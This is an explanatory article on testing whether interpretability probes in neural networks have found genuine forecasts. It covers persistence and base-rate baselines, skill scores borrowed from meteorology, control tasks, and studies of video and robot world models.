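# Testing whether a probe has found a forecast: controls for persistence, base rates and leakage

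## What is claimed when a probe finds a forecast inside a model?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activity contains. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records numbers that it computes along the way, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property from those numbers alone. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probing to identify a large number of such properties, many of them grammatical (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

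More recently, researchers have used probes to predict things that have not happened yet, such as the word that will end a line of verse, the correctness of an answer that the model is still writing, or the next frames of a video. When a probe scores well, saying that the network "represents the future" is sometimes justified. But that phrase covers claims of very different strength, and a probe can score well even if most of them are false.

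### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state. In a transformer, the dominant design for current language models, each layer adds to the vector that comes up from the layer below:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

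Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is there. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each at a single position of Google's Gemma-4-31B, so there are many numbers to read. Models of this kind attend only to the current and earlier positions, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

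The simplest probe is linear. It computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and g turns the raw result into a prediction. The researcher freezes the network, fits W and b on examples that pair a hidden state with what happened next, and scores the probe on held-out examples. For yes/no outcomes, a common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For quantities, R² gives the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

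A probe shows what can be read from a network's hidden states, but researchers have to intervene on the network to learn whether it uses that information. One method is activation patching. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applies it to rhyming couplets, where the model has to continue a line ending in "fright". The researchers replace one hidden state in that run with the corresponding state from a run on a line with a different rhyme. If the second line now ends on the other rhyme, the replaced state was helping to carry the rhyme to the output. Another method, steering, adds a vector to the hidden state, giving h + αv, where v is often the average hidden state for one behaviour minus the average for another, and α sets the strength. Steering can change several things at once, so a changed output is evidence of influence but reveals little about the mechanism.

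### The world's future and the model's own

A probe may predict an event in the world or the model's own later output. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) used probes to predict what would happen next to simulated agents, with an AUROC of 0.60 for an upcoming contact, 0.65 for successful consumption and 0.58 for a hit from a threat. In work on language models, probes more often predict the model's own output. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists probes for whether a model will refuse a request, whether it will hallucinate, and which final answer it will give.

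The difference matters because hidden states produce the model's output. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so some relation between early hidden states and later words is unsurprising. But a simulated agent's surroundings may contain things the agent has not observed.

Correctness depends both on the answer the model writes and on an external standard for whether that answer is right. When the model's output is sampled, even a perfect reader of the text so far can only give a probability that the answer will be correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probability by restarting the model from the same partial solution 8 or sometimes 16 times and counting how often it reaches a correct answer.

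### The input sets a ceiling

Whichever target the researcher picks, a hidden state cannot contain more information about it than the input does. Let x be everything the network has received up to the moment of measurement, including any tokens it has itself written. Let h be a hidden state and Y the later event. The mutual information I(x;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|x) is the number of bits by which x reduces the uncertainty H about Y. The network computes h from x with fixed weights, so for someone who already has x, h adds nothing: I(h;Y|x) = 0. The information in x and h together can be split in two ways,

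I(x;Y) + I(h;Y|x) = I(h;Y) + I(x;Y|h)

and since the second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative,

I(h;Y) ≤ I(x;Y).

No layer of a model can carry more information about an outcome than the input does, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Suppose the outcome is "yes" half the time, and the best possible prediction from the input is right with probability 0.8 on every case. The input then reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so it carries 0.28 bits about the outcome. No layer can carry more than that, and no probe can beat 80% accuracy except by luck on a small test set.

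Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an earlier language model. They showed that if no two sentences share a representation, the two sides are equal, so the representation contains exactly the information in the sentence. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that transformers that write text almost surely give different prompts different final hidden states. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models.

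Their proof also covers an untrained network with random weights. Its final hidden state has as much information about the future as the prompt has, but nobody would say that the network forecasts anything. Whether the hidden state contains information about Y therefore does not depend on what the network has learned, so it is probably the wrong question to ask.

What a network can do is make information easier to use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and the plain version carry the same information about the document's topic, but only one is any use to a reader without the key. To capture this they restrict the reader to a family V of functions, for instance all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as that of the best reader in the family:

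H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) over all f in V

where f[R](Y) is the probability that the reader f, given R, assigns to the event that actually occurred. Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the reader receives R. Computation can increase it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result by another route, proving that the data-processing inequality fails for its own, Bayesian measure of information.

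Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. For forecasts, the second view seems clearly better, because a perfect probe would show only how predictable Y is from x, and nothing about the hidden states.

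### Beyond what?

A forward-looking representation is information about a later event that the network has put into usable form and that goes beyond what some simpler source provides. The simpler source might be the current video frame, the last word, the overall frequency of each outcome, or a few features of the prompt. A claim to have found such a representation is incomplete unless the simpler source is specified.

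Hewitt and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Call the simpler source B. They train one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h, and subtract:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Comparing a probe on h alone with a probe on B alone does not measure what h adds to B. A hidden state that contained information about only the cases B gets wrong would do worse than B in that comparison, even though it would add a great deal to B. In ELMo, an older language model, the plain comparison gave two successive layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself. The conditional version, which measures what each layer adds to the word, gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, removing about half of the apparent gap between the layers.

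One of Subhnil and colleagues' results shows how much the choice of B matters. Their probe predicted whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct with an AUROC of 0.81, which is strong compared with 0.5 for guessing. But a classifier that received only eleven features of the written solution, such as the number and length of its sentences, reached 0.77 or 0.78 depending on the model. The researchers had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as use of the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the hidden states contributed something, but far less than one would infer from the AUROC of 0.81 alone.

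### Four other ways to get a high score

Persistence can look like forecasting. In a settled summer, someone who always predicts that tomorrow will be like today will often be right, and much of the next video frame is likewise the same as the current one. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026), which studies a video model for controlling robots, therefore has its probes predict the change between the current and future frames, so that they don't score well just by predicting a static background. It also subtracts the score of a version of the model trained without future frames as targets, because the scene and the robot's posture already limit what can happen next.

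A probe can predict an outcome accurately just because that outcome is common. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs the same token. A probe would predict its future words very well, but there would be nothing to discover. The problem is harder to notice when base rates differ between groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe for correctness can succeed by recognising hard questions. Once the baseline included question difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions, though they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

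Leakage can let a probe score well without finding a forecast, because the prompt may already reveal the answer. Sion had to drop one target after an audit found that it always coincided with the smallest reward printed in the prompt.

A flexible probe can compute a forecast itself from hidden states that only describe the present, much as a chess engine can find mate in three from a photograph of the board. Researchers therefore also test probes on control tasks, where the labels are random. Linear probes are less likely to compute the forecast themselves, but they still can. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed transformed pairs of coordinates through a network with random weights, and at a width of about 100 units a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly.

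In the notation above, persistence, base rates and any leak the researcher has identified are choices of B. The choice of V, the family of readers, limits what the probe itself can compute. A good choice of B does not make up for a bad choice of V, or vice versa.

### Content, computation and guidance

A result that survives all of these controls still leaves open what the network does with the information. Sion distinguishes three claims. *Future-directed content* means the hidden states contain information about possible later states. *Prospective computation* means the network carries out operations that construct, update or organise that information. *Causal guidance* means the information contributes to what the network finally does.

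Finding a forecast inside a model does not show that the model computed it, because the model may have stored the prediction during training. Some learning systems keep a record, called a successor representation, of which states tend to follow which, and can use it to choose flexibly without simulating each path. A probe might decode the same future from such a record as from a step-by-step simulation. Tracking how the signal develops from layer to layer does not help much to distinguish the two, because layers are stages of processing, not moments in an imagined sequence. Evidence for computation would have to come from something like varying how much search a task requires and looking for matching changes inside the network.

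Decoding a forecast from a model's hidden state does not show that the forecast guides what the model writes later. In the largest model Ma and Rui tested from each of three families, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, before the second line began. Patching that state redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, and in at most 63% of samples. In the other two models, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information about the rhyme word to the line break without anything later using it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) suggests that information about the future could also be decodable because it helps the model make its current prediction.

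A network could also compute a continuation that no later layer uses. A successful patch shows that a hidden state affects the output, but not whether its content was stored or newly constructed. Computation and guidance are therefore separate claims that need separate experiments, and neither implies the other.

Some researchers require more than guidance before they use the word "planning". Hanna and Ameisen require that the representation cause the later word and also shape the words that lead up to it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would probably have come next anyway, so this is not planning by their definition. A representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" instead of "a" does count. *Detecting and Characterizing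 Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction.

A probe's failure is no easier to interpret than its success, because a null result applies only to that probe, on those hidden states and that data. Sion's first probe failed its test, but it later turned out that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt.

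## How much of the future can be guessed from the present and from base rates?

In a desert, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every morning will nearly always be right without knowing anything about the weather. Meteorologists therefore distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its skill. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance or persistence. Probing studies need the same distinction, because a probe can often predict the future fairly well from a hidden state that describes only the present.

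### Skill scores

A persistence baseline forecasts from the present state alone, in the simplest case by copying it. A base-rate baseline forecasts from how often each outcome occurs, overall or within a known group. Meteorologists call the base-rate forecast climatology; for words, it is how often each word occurs in a body of text. A skill score gives the share of a reference forecast's error that another forecast removes:

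skill = 1 − error / error_ref

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, skill is (score − score_ref) / (perfect score − score_ref). If copying the present is right 90% of the time and a probe is right 92% of the time, the probe makes a fifth fewer errors, so its skill is 0.2.

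The result depends heavily on the reference. Murphy (1992) noted in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists generally agreed they should use whichever naive method, climatology or persistence, was more accurate. They had known for some 30 years that a weighted average of the two beats both, but this had little effect on how they scored forecasts. Murphy compared the errors of all three and expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if the weighted average became the reference.

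*An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997) presents a reference forecast for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The forecast combines persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology. Knaff and Landsea chose its inputs to avoid "any pretense of predictive ability" based on physics. A physical model of the Pacific should at least beat it.

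Economists and business forecasters use a similar idea. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error from predicting that each value in the fitting data will equal the one before it. Percentage errors become infinite or undefined when a series contains zeros, and this scaled error avoids that problem. A value of 2 means that the forecast's errors are on average about twice as large as those of one-step copying on the fitting data. The divisor is still the one-step error when the forecast looks ten steps ahead, so a value above 1 doesn't show that copying would have done better over the same ten steps.

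*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* points out that a perfect skill score is often unattainable, because a forecaster cannot remove all uncertainty about the initial conditions. It also argues that the skill-score versions of some common measures are biased. Both are reasons to report the raw errors alongside the skill score.

### A sequence that allows no foresight

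A sequence of 0s and 1s might record whether it rains in each hour at a weather station. A fifth of the values are 1. After a 1, the next value is 1 with probability 0.6, and after a 0 it is 1 with probability 0.1. Once the present value is known, nothing else helps a forecaster predict the next one.

Suppose a value is 1 20% of the time and 0 otherwise, and that a 1 is followed by another 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 by another 0 with probability 0.9. Copying the present value then predicts the next one correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%, while always guessing 0 is right 80% of the time. If a probe predicts the next value with 84% accuracy, the hidden state need only contain the present value.

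Probabilities are more informative than yes/no guesses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Someone who always gives the base rate of 0.2 gets a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Someone who gives 0.6 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0 gets

0.2 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12

These probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the event happens. Their skill relative to the base rate is 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25, and their AUROC is 0.75. Both scores would look respectable in a probing paper, although the probabilities contain no information about the future beyond what the present value provides.

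Comparing with raw copying does not help, because the calibrated forecast has a skill of 0.25 relative to both copying and the base rate. If we treat copying as a forecast of 0% or 100%, its Brier score equals its error rate, 0.16, which happens to be the base rate's score too.

Further ahead, the two references come apart:

| Steps ahead | Accuracy of copying | Accuracy of always guessing 0 | Brier score, calibrated | Skill over base rate | Skill over copying |
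|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 76% | 80% | 0.150 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 72% | 80% | 0.158 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Two steps ahead, a 1 leads to another 1 with probability only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and copying the present value is less accurate than always guessing the more common value. A probe with 79% accuracy would comfortably beat copying but still do worse than that constant guess. The last column seems to me more misleading. The present value becomes less useful with distance, yet the calibrated forecast's skill relative to copying rises, because copying gets worse faster. Someone who compared the probe only with copying might conclude that the network predicts further ahead than it does.

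These numbers follow a general pattern. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a sequence with a time-shifted copy of itself; call it ρ for a given shift. In the example it is 0.5 for one step, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. For any series whose average and variance σ² do not drift, the mean squared errors are:

base rate: σ²

copying: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

calibrated persistence: σ²(1 − ρ²)

The calibrated forecast starts from the long-run average and moves a fraction ρ, the autocorrelation, of the way towards the present value. This is Murphy's weighted average with the best weights. Copying the present value beats the base rate only while ρ is above 0.5. In *Forecasting* (Fraedrich, 2007), the first two formulas describe a simple artificial atmosphere in which the autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.8, copying beats the base rate for three steps and does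 worse from the fourth. The calibrated forecast is never worse than copying or the base rate, though its advantage over the base rate eventually becomes too small to matter.

Fraedrich also gives figures for real rain in Hamburg. Persistence has a Brier score of about 0.29 and climatology 0.25. A simple calibrated model based only on whether the present sky is clear, overcast or rainy scores 0.19. Adding pressure and other measurements from the same station lowers this to 0.15, and adding an upstream station lowers it to 0.14. The full model has a skill of 0.44 relative to climatology, but only 0.26 relative to the model based on the present sky.

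A study that tests a probe for foresight therefore needs both references, recalculated at every horizon. The researcher should calibrate the persistence reference by fitting a small model that predicts the outcome from the present state, using the same training examples as the probe. This takes little compute compared with running a large network. If the series has momentum, the small model should also receive the recent trend, as in Knaff and Landsea's scheme. A robot arm that has moved steadily left for half a second will probably be further left a tenth of a second later, and extrapolating that motion takes no understanding of the task.

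### Base rates within groups

A single overall base rate is a weak reference when the data mix groups that behave differently. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Always predicting the overall rate of 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who can tell only whether a question is easy predicts 0.9 or 0.3, which lowers the Brier score to 0.15, a skill of 0.38, and gives an AUROC of 0.81. Yet this forecaster cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions of equal difficulty.

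Meteorologists face the same problem when they combine forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006) warned that several common measures can misestimate skill, including the Brier skill score and a score based on the ROC curve. A set of forecasts that covers both a desert and a rainforest will look skilful even if it only predicts each place's usual weather.

Researchers can correct for this by using the base rate within each group as the reference, or by calculating the score separately within each group and then averaging. For probes, the groups might be question types, robot tasks, or individual videos. Control tasks with random labels can use the same groups. But the researcher has to know what the groups are, which is hard. Sorting questions into "easy" and "hard", for example, still leaves differences in difficulty within each group, and a probe can pick up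 on those.

### Two ways to remove the present from the score

One remedy is to make the probe predict the change between now and later instead of the later state. A probe that only copies the present then predicts no change, so it scores zero when measured against a no-change baseline. Fraedrich similarly points out that weather forecasts have skill in predicting the rate of change only if they are better than persistence.

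But this does not remove all the information in the present value. In the binary sequence, if the present value is 1, the only possible changes are 0 and −1, so a forecaster who knows the present value can do much better than "no change". Relative to "no change", the calibrated forecast has skills of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.44, the same as in the last column of the table. In general this skill is (1 − ρ)/2, so it rises towards 0.5 as the autocorrelation ρ falls towards 0. Unusual values tend to return to the average, and a probe that has learned only this will appear to predict change.

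The other remedy is to use Hewitt and colleagues' comparison to test what the hidden states add to a simpler source, in this case the present state and the group base rates. In the binary example, hidden states that encode only the present value would add nothing.

Now suppose the network has also picked up a warning sign that appears before half of the switches from 0 to 1 and at no other time. A forecaster who knows both the present value and the warning sign has a Brier score of 0.086, a skill of 0.28 relative to calibrated persistence. This time the skill reflects real foresight. Relative to the base rate the skill is 0.46, but more than half of that comes from the present value. Accuracy would rise only from 84% to 88%, so a study that reported only accuracy could easily miss the warning sign.

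The additive test has a weakness too, because it assumes that the researcher has described the present well. If the reference model receives a blurred or incomplete version of the present and the hidden states contain a sharper one, the hidden states will improve the forecast even if they encode only the present. This isn't a problem for a sequence of 0s and 1s, but it is a serious one for video, because a frame can be described in many ways, some far better for forecasting than others.

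### A video model with its predictor switched off

*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the description of the present from the model under test. The study covers world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop and that roboticists use in control systems. Each model has an encoder, which turns a clip into features, and a predictor, which uses them to forecast the features of a later clip.

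In each trial, a model receives a few seconds of first-person household video and must pick what comes next from eleven candidate clips. One is the true continuation, and the other ten come from elsewhere in the same video, so recognising the kitchen doesn't help. None of the ten overlaps the clip the model was shown. The position of the right answer varies at random, so the base rate is 1/11, or 0.091. The model's choice is the candidate whose features are closest to its forecast, by the distance measure used in training. No trained probe is involved, so the prediction cannot come from a probe.

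Maheshwari pairs this with a control that skips the predictor and uses the features of the present clip as the forecast. The control's choice is the candidate that most resembles what just happened. The encoder, the trials and the measure of distance stay the same, so the difference between the two scores is what the predictor contributes. On 27,000 trials from 704 videos, the results were as follows, with the last column converting the difference into a skill score:

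| Model | Full model | Predictor off | Predictor adds | Share of the control's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.736 | 0.444 | +0.291 | 52% |
| V-JEPA 2, larger | 0.437 | 0.396 | +0.041 | 7% |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller | 0.424 | 0.396 | +0.028 | 5% |
| LeWM | 0.201 | 0.208 | −0.007 | −1% |
| DINO-WM | 0.136 | 0.315 | −0.179 | −26% |

V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 are video models from Meta. Both versions of V-JEPA 2 score more than four times the chance rate, but they keep nearly all of that score without the predictor, so the score alone is not good evidence of prediction. V-JEPA 2.1 gains a lot from its predictor, though the encoder and the continuity of the video still account for more than half of its score of 0.736.

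The uncertainty is small. Maheshwari calculated the intervals by resampling whole videos, because trials from the same video resemble each other. The interval for the predictor's contribution was 0.281 to 0.302 in V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.021 to 0.036 in the smaller V-JEPA 2. The larger V-JEPA 2 has no control of its own. Maheshwari compares it with the control built on the smaller model's encoder, so the larger model's +0.041 may partly reflect a better encoder.

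DINO-WM is the clearest case of a misleading score. It beats chance, which suggests that its predictor helps, but removing the predictor more than doubles the score. DINO-WM and LeWM learned from a simulated task in which a robot pushes an object, and their predictors take the robot's actions as input. Household video has no robot actions, so Maheshwari supplied zeros. As Maheshwari acknowledges, the amount by which the predictor lowers the score therefore reveals little about how DINO-WM performs in its own setting. The result still shows that a model can beat chance even when its predictor makes it worse.

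V-JEPA 2 also falls below its control at the shortest horizon, although the same explanation does not apply to it. When the continuation lasts one second, the smaller model scores 0.452 and copying scores 0.500. At four seconds, the model scores 0.361 and copying scores 0.258. The average gain of +0.028 therefore combines a loss of about 0.05 at one second with a gain of about 0.10 at four, so the baseline has to be recalculated at every horizon. The average also depends on the mix of horizons, and more than a quarter of the trials were at one second. V-JEPA 2.1's predictor, by contrast, adds between 0.27 and 0.31 at every horizon, while copying drops from 0.554 to 0.308.

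With every predictor off, the control scores range from 0.208 for LeWM's small encoder, which was trained in simulation, to 0.444 for V-JEPA 2.1's. The persistence baseline for a video therefore depends on the encoder. If Maheshwari had used LeWM's features as the control for every model, V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to predict very well.

The study has several limits. Choosing among eleven clips is easier than producing a forecast, and a model can choose correctly even if its predicted features are far from the real ones. All the videos show household tasks. Only one version of V-JEPA 2.1 was suitable for the test, and it differs from V-JEPA 2 in several ways, so the results cannot show which difference made its predictor better. No people took the test, so the 26% of trials that V-JEPA 2.1 gets wrong may include many that nobody could get right. The test involves no robot, and a predictor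 that does well on it might not be useful for control.

The control is raw copying, not calibrated persistence. A predictor could gain something over it by learning how features typically drift over a few seconds, much as the calibrated forecast in the binary example moves part of the way back to the average. A simple linear map from present features to later ones would be a harder baseline to beat. I suspect V-JEPA 2.1's large advantage would mostly remain against that baseline, but the small contributions for V-JEPA 2 might not.

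### Displacement targets in robot models

Probes on recent robot models show the effect of the choice of target. In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controller made of two networks. The slower one reads the instructions, demonstrations and history, and passes a single hidden state to the faster one, which produces the movements. They trained some versions of the slower network to predict how the camera image's features would change over the next 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. They then fitted linear probes to predict the same changes from the hidden state, and scored them as 1 − (probe's error / error of predicting no change), a skill score with copying the present as the reference.

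Without training on future images, the hidden state gave scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35 at the three horizons. With that training, the scores were 0.16 to 0.17, 0.31 to 0.34, and 0.41 to 0.46, depending on the version. All are above zero, so the probes beat copying at every horizon.

A return to the average could explain why the scores rise with the horizon, which may seem odd for a forecast. In a steady series, it could produce scores of up to 0.5 with no knowledge beyond the present. Jung and colleagues also probed the extra hidden states they had trained specifically for each horizon, and these scored 0.52 at one second and 0.59 at two. Those scores are harder to explain this way, though robot episodes have a beginning and an end, so they are not really steady series.

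Other comparisons in the same paper are more convincing than the absolute scores. Removing the robot's earlier observations, while keeping the current ones, the task and the demonstrations, lowered the one-second scores by 0.10 to 0.14. So the hidden state predicts the change partly from the past, not from the current image alone. This is still not quite foresight, because the past may only reveal which way the arm is moving or which step of the task comes next.

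Jung and colleagues also had the probe choose between the true change and a change from a nearby moment in the same episode. Predicting no change was right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The probes were right 67% to 69% of the time with the additional training and 62% to 63% without it. This kind of test seems underused to me, because it makes the persistence baseline weak by design and so avoids arguments about how much to subtract for it.

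*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* also uses probes to predict displacement, but compares them with a baseline that always predicts the average change instead of no change. This baseline is slightly stricter because the average is the best constant guess, but it also fails to account for a return to the average. A probe at the first layer of the video network explained 69% of the variation in the main component of the displacement, and a probe at layer 20 explained 89%. Most of what a probe can predict about the change is therefore available before the network has done much processing of the current frame.

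That is why subtracting a second model, trained only to produce actions, matters so much in that study. The gap between the two models is small in early layers and grows with depth. It measures only what training on future frames added, not all the information about the future in either model. A network trained only on actions may also have learned to predict future events, and the subtraction would hide that.

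The same paper contains an example of the additive approach. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the displacement from the robot's current state and the actions it then took, and kept only the part of the displacement that the model did not predict. This removes more than a persistence control does, because it also removes the effects of the robot's own movements. They then erased the directions in the hidden states that encoded the remainder. In an existing model, Fast-WAM, this changed the robot's actions only slightly more than erasing random directions did. In layers 14 to 17, for instance, the shift was 0.36, compared with 0.27 for random directions, where 1 is the variation between two ordinary runs. So the hidden states still held some information about the future after a strict control, but the robot made little use of it.

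Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *W2A*, chose a different target. Their probe predicts where the robot's gripper and the objects will be in the image, in pixels, rather than how far they will have moved. They compared a controller that had learned from a video model's features with the same controller without that training:

| Average error in pixels | Now | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
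| Without the video model's features | 6.4 | 13.7 | 23.8 |
| With them | 5.9 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

The improvement at ten steps is large, and it does not come from locating things better in the present, since the errors for "now" are almost equal. This is good evidence that the additional training changed what the controller represents. But Zhang and colleagues give no error for copying the current positions, so readers can't tell whether an error of 13.1 pixels makes for a good forecast. Both controllers are more accurate than copying if the gripper and objects typically move 30 pixels in ten steps, but less accurate if they move 10.

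The probe reads from the part of the network that computes the robot's next 16 actions, which cover the ten steps the probe is predicting. To predict the gripper's position, it may need only the present position and those planned movements. Predicting the positions of objects would be a better test, particularly objects the robot is not holding, but the table combines them with the gripper.

Papers in this field often omit baselines. *Persistence Floors* (2026) checked 20 recent papers on world models for a trivial baseline, such as copying the last frame or predicting a constant. Six reported task success but no measure of prediction quality. Of the other 14, only one measured a trivial baseline. Its model forecast the force on a real robot 0.4 seconds ahead, scoring 0.43 in one case and 0.47 in another. Persistence scored 0.23 and 0.31, so the model's skill was 0.26 and 0.23. The model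 therefore added less in the case where its raw score was higher.

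## Is the probe itself doing the predicting?

A probe that beats even the best persistence baseline may still be making the forecast itself. Suppose a hidden state contains the position and velocity of a ball rolling across a video. A linear probe can add twice the velocity to the position to get the ball's position two seconds later, even if the network never computes it. If the same scenes recur in the data, a more flexible probe can also learn to recognise each one and memorise what came next.

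Calculating and memorising need different controls. Most of the debate about probes concerns memorising, and the standard control for it is the control task.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, an adverb or one of 43 other categories. They probed ELMo's hidden states. Their procedure has four steps:

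1. List every distinct word in the texts and draw a random tag for each, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. Give every occurrence of a word the same random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design, on the same hidden states, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract this probe's accuracy on held-out text from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

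The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Each word therefore has to keep the same tag wherever it occurs. If "dog" got a new random tag each time, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and the control could not measure how much the probe can memorise.

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
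|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes gain 0.1 points on the real task, but they can also reproduce arbitrary tags for more than 90% of words. This shows that they had the capacity to memorise the real tags, not that they did so. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, instead lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

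A simple probe is not always good enough. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. But the probe with the hidden layer scored higher still, 93.0%, on the random version of the task. Its lead on the real task could come from information that the simplest probe can't extract or from its own capacity, and measuring selectivity doesn't show which.

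### What does selectivity measure?

Control scores depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. With the same linear probe, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on the word's identity.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, turned this dependence into an objection. Their method has no separate classifier. It trains a set of vectors that go in front of the input and reads the answer from GPT-2's own next-token prediction. They compared it with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

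| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, 19.80, because it does so well on the control task. This suggests that prompting learns much of the tagging itself. But on the copy with random weights, prompting barely beats the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, while both probes do far better, which suggests the opposite. Prompting's accuracy on random tags also drops from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the copy, so it cannot measure only the method's own capacity.

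Li and colleagues are right that a control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, though Hewitt and Liang had already stressed that the two produce accuracy together. Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose between probes for the same hidden states, but a poor way to rank networks, because a network can get low selectivity simply by making words easy to identify.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising a probe for memorising. They point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in the training data. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. The control task is also easier than real language in one respect, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. They see no difference in information between a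 probe that extracts a property and one that learns it.

Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the strongest probe available and vary its input. They compare the full hidden state with a reduced version, such as the identity of the word alone, and call the difference in information the gain. For English parts of speech, BERT's hidden states gave 0.16 bits more than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore the sentence. In six of eleven languages the estimated gain was negative, which the true gain cannot be, because BERT's hidden state already determines the word. So even strong probes failed to extract all the information in the hidden states, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that "ease of extraction" matters and that nobody had defined it well.

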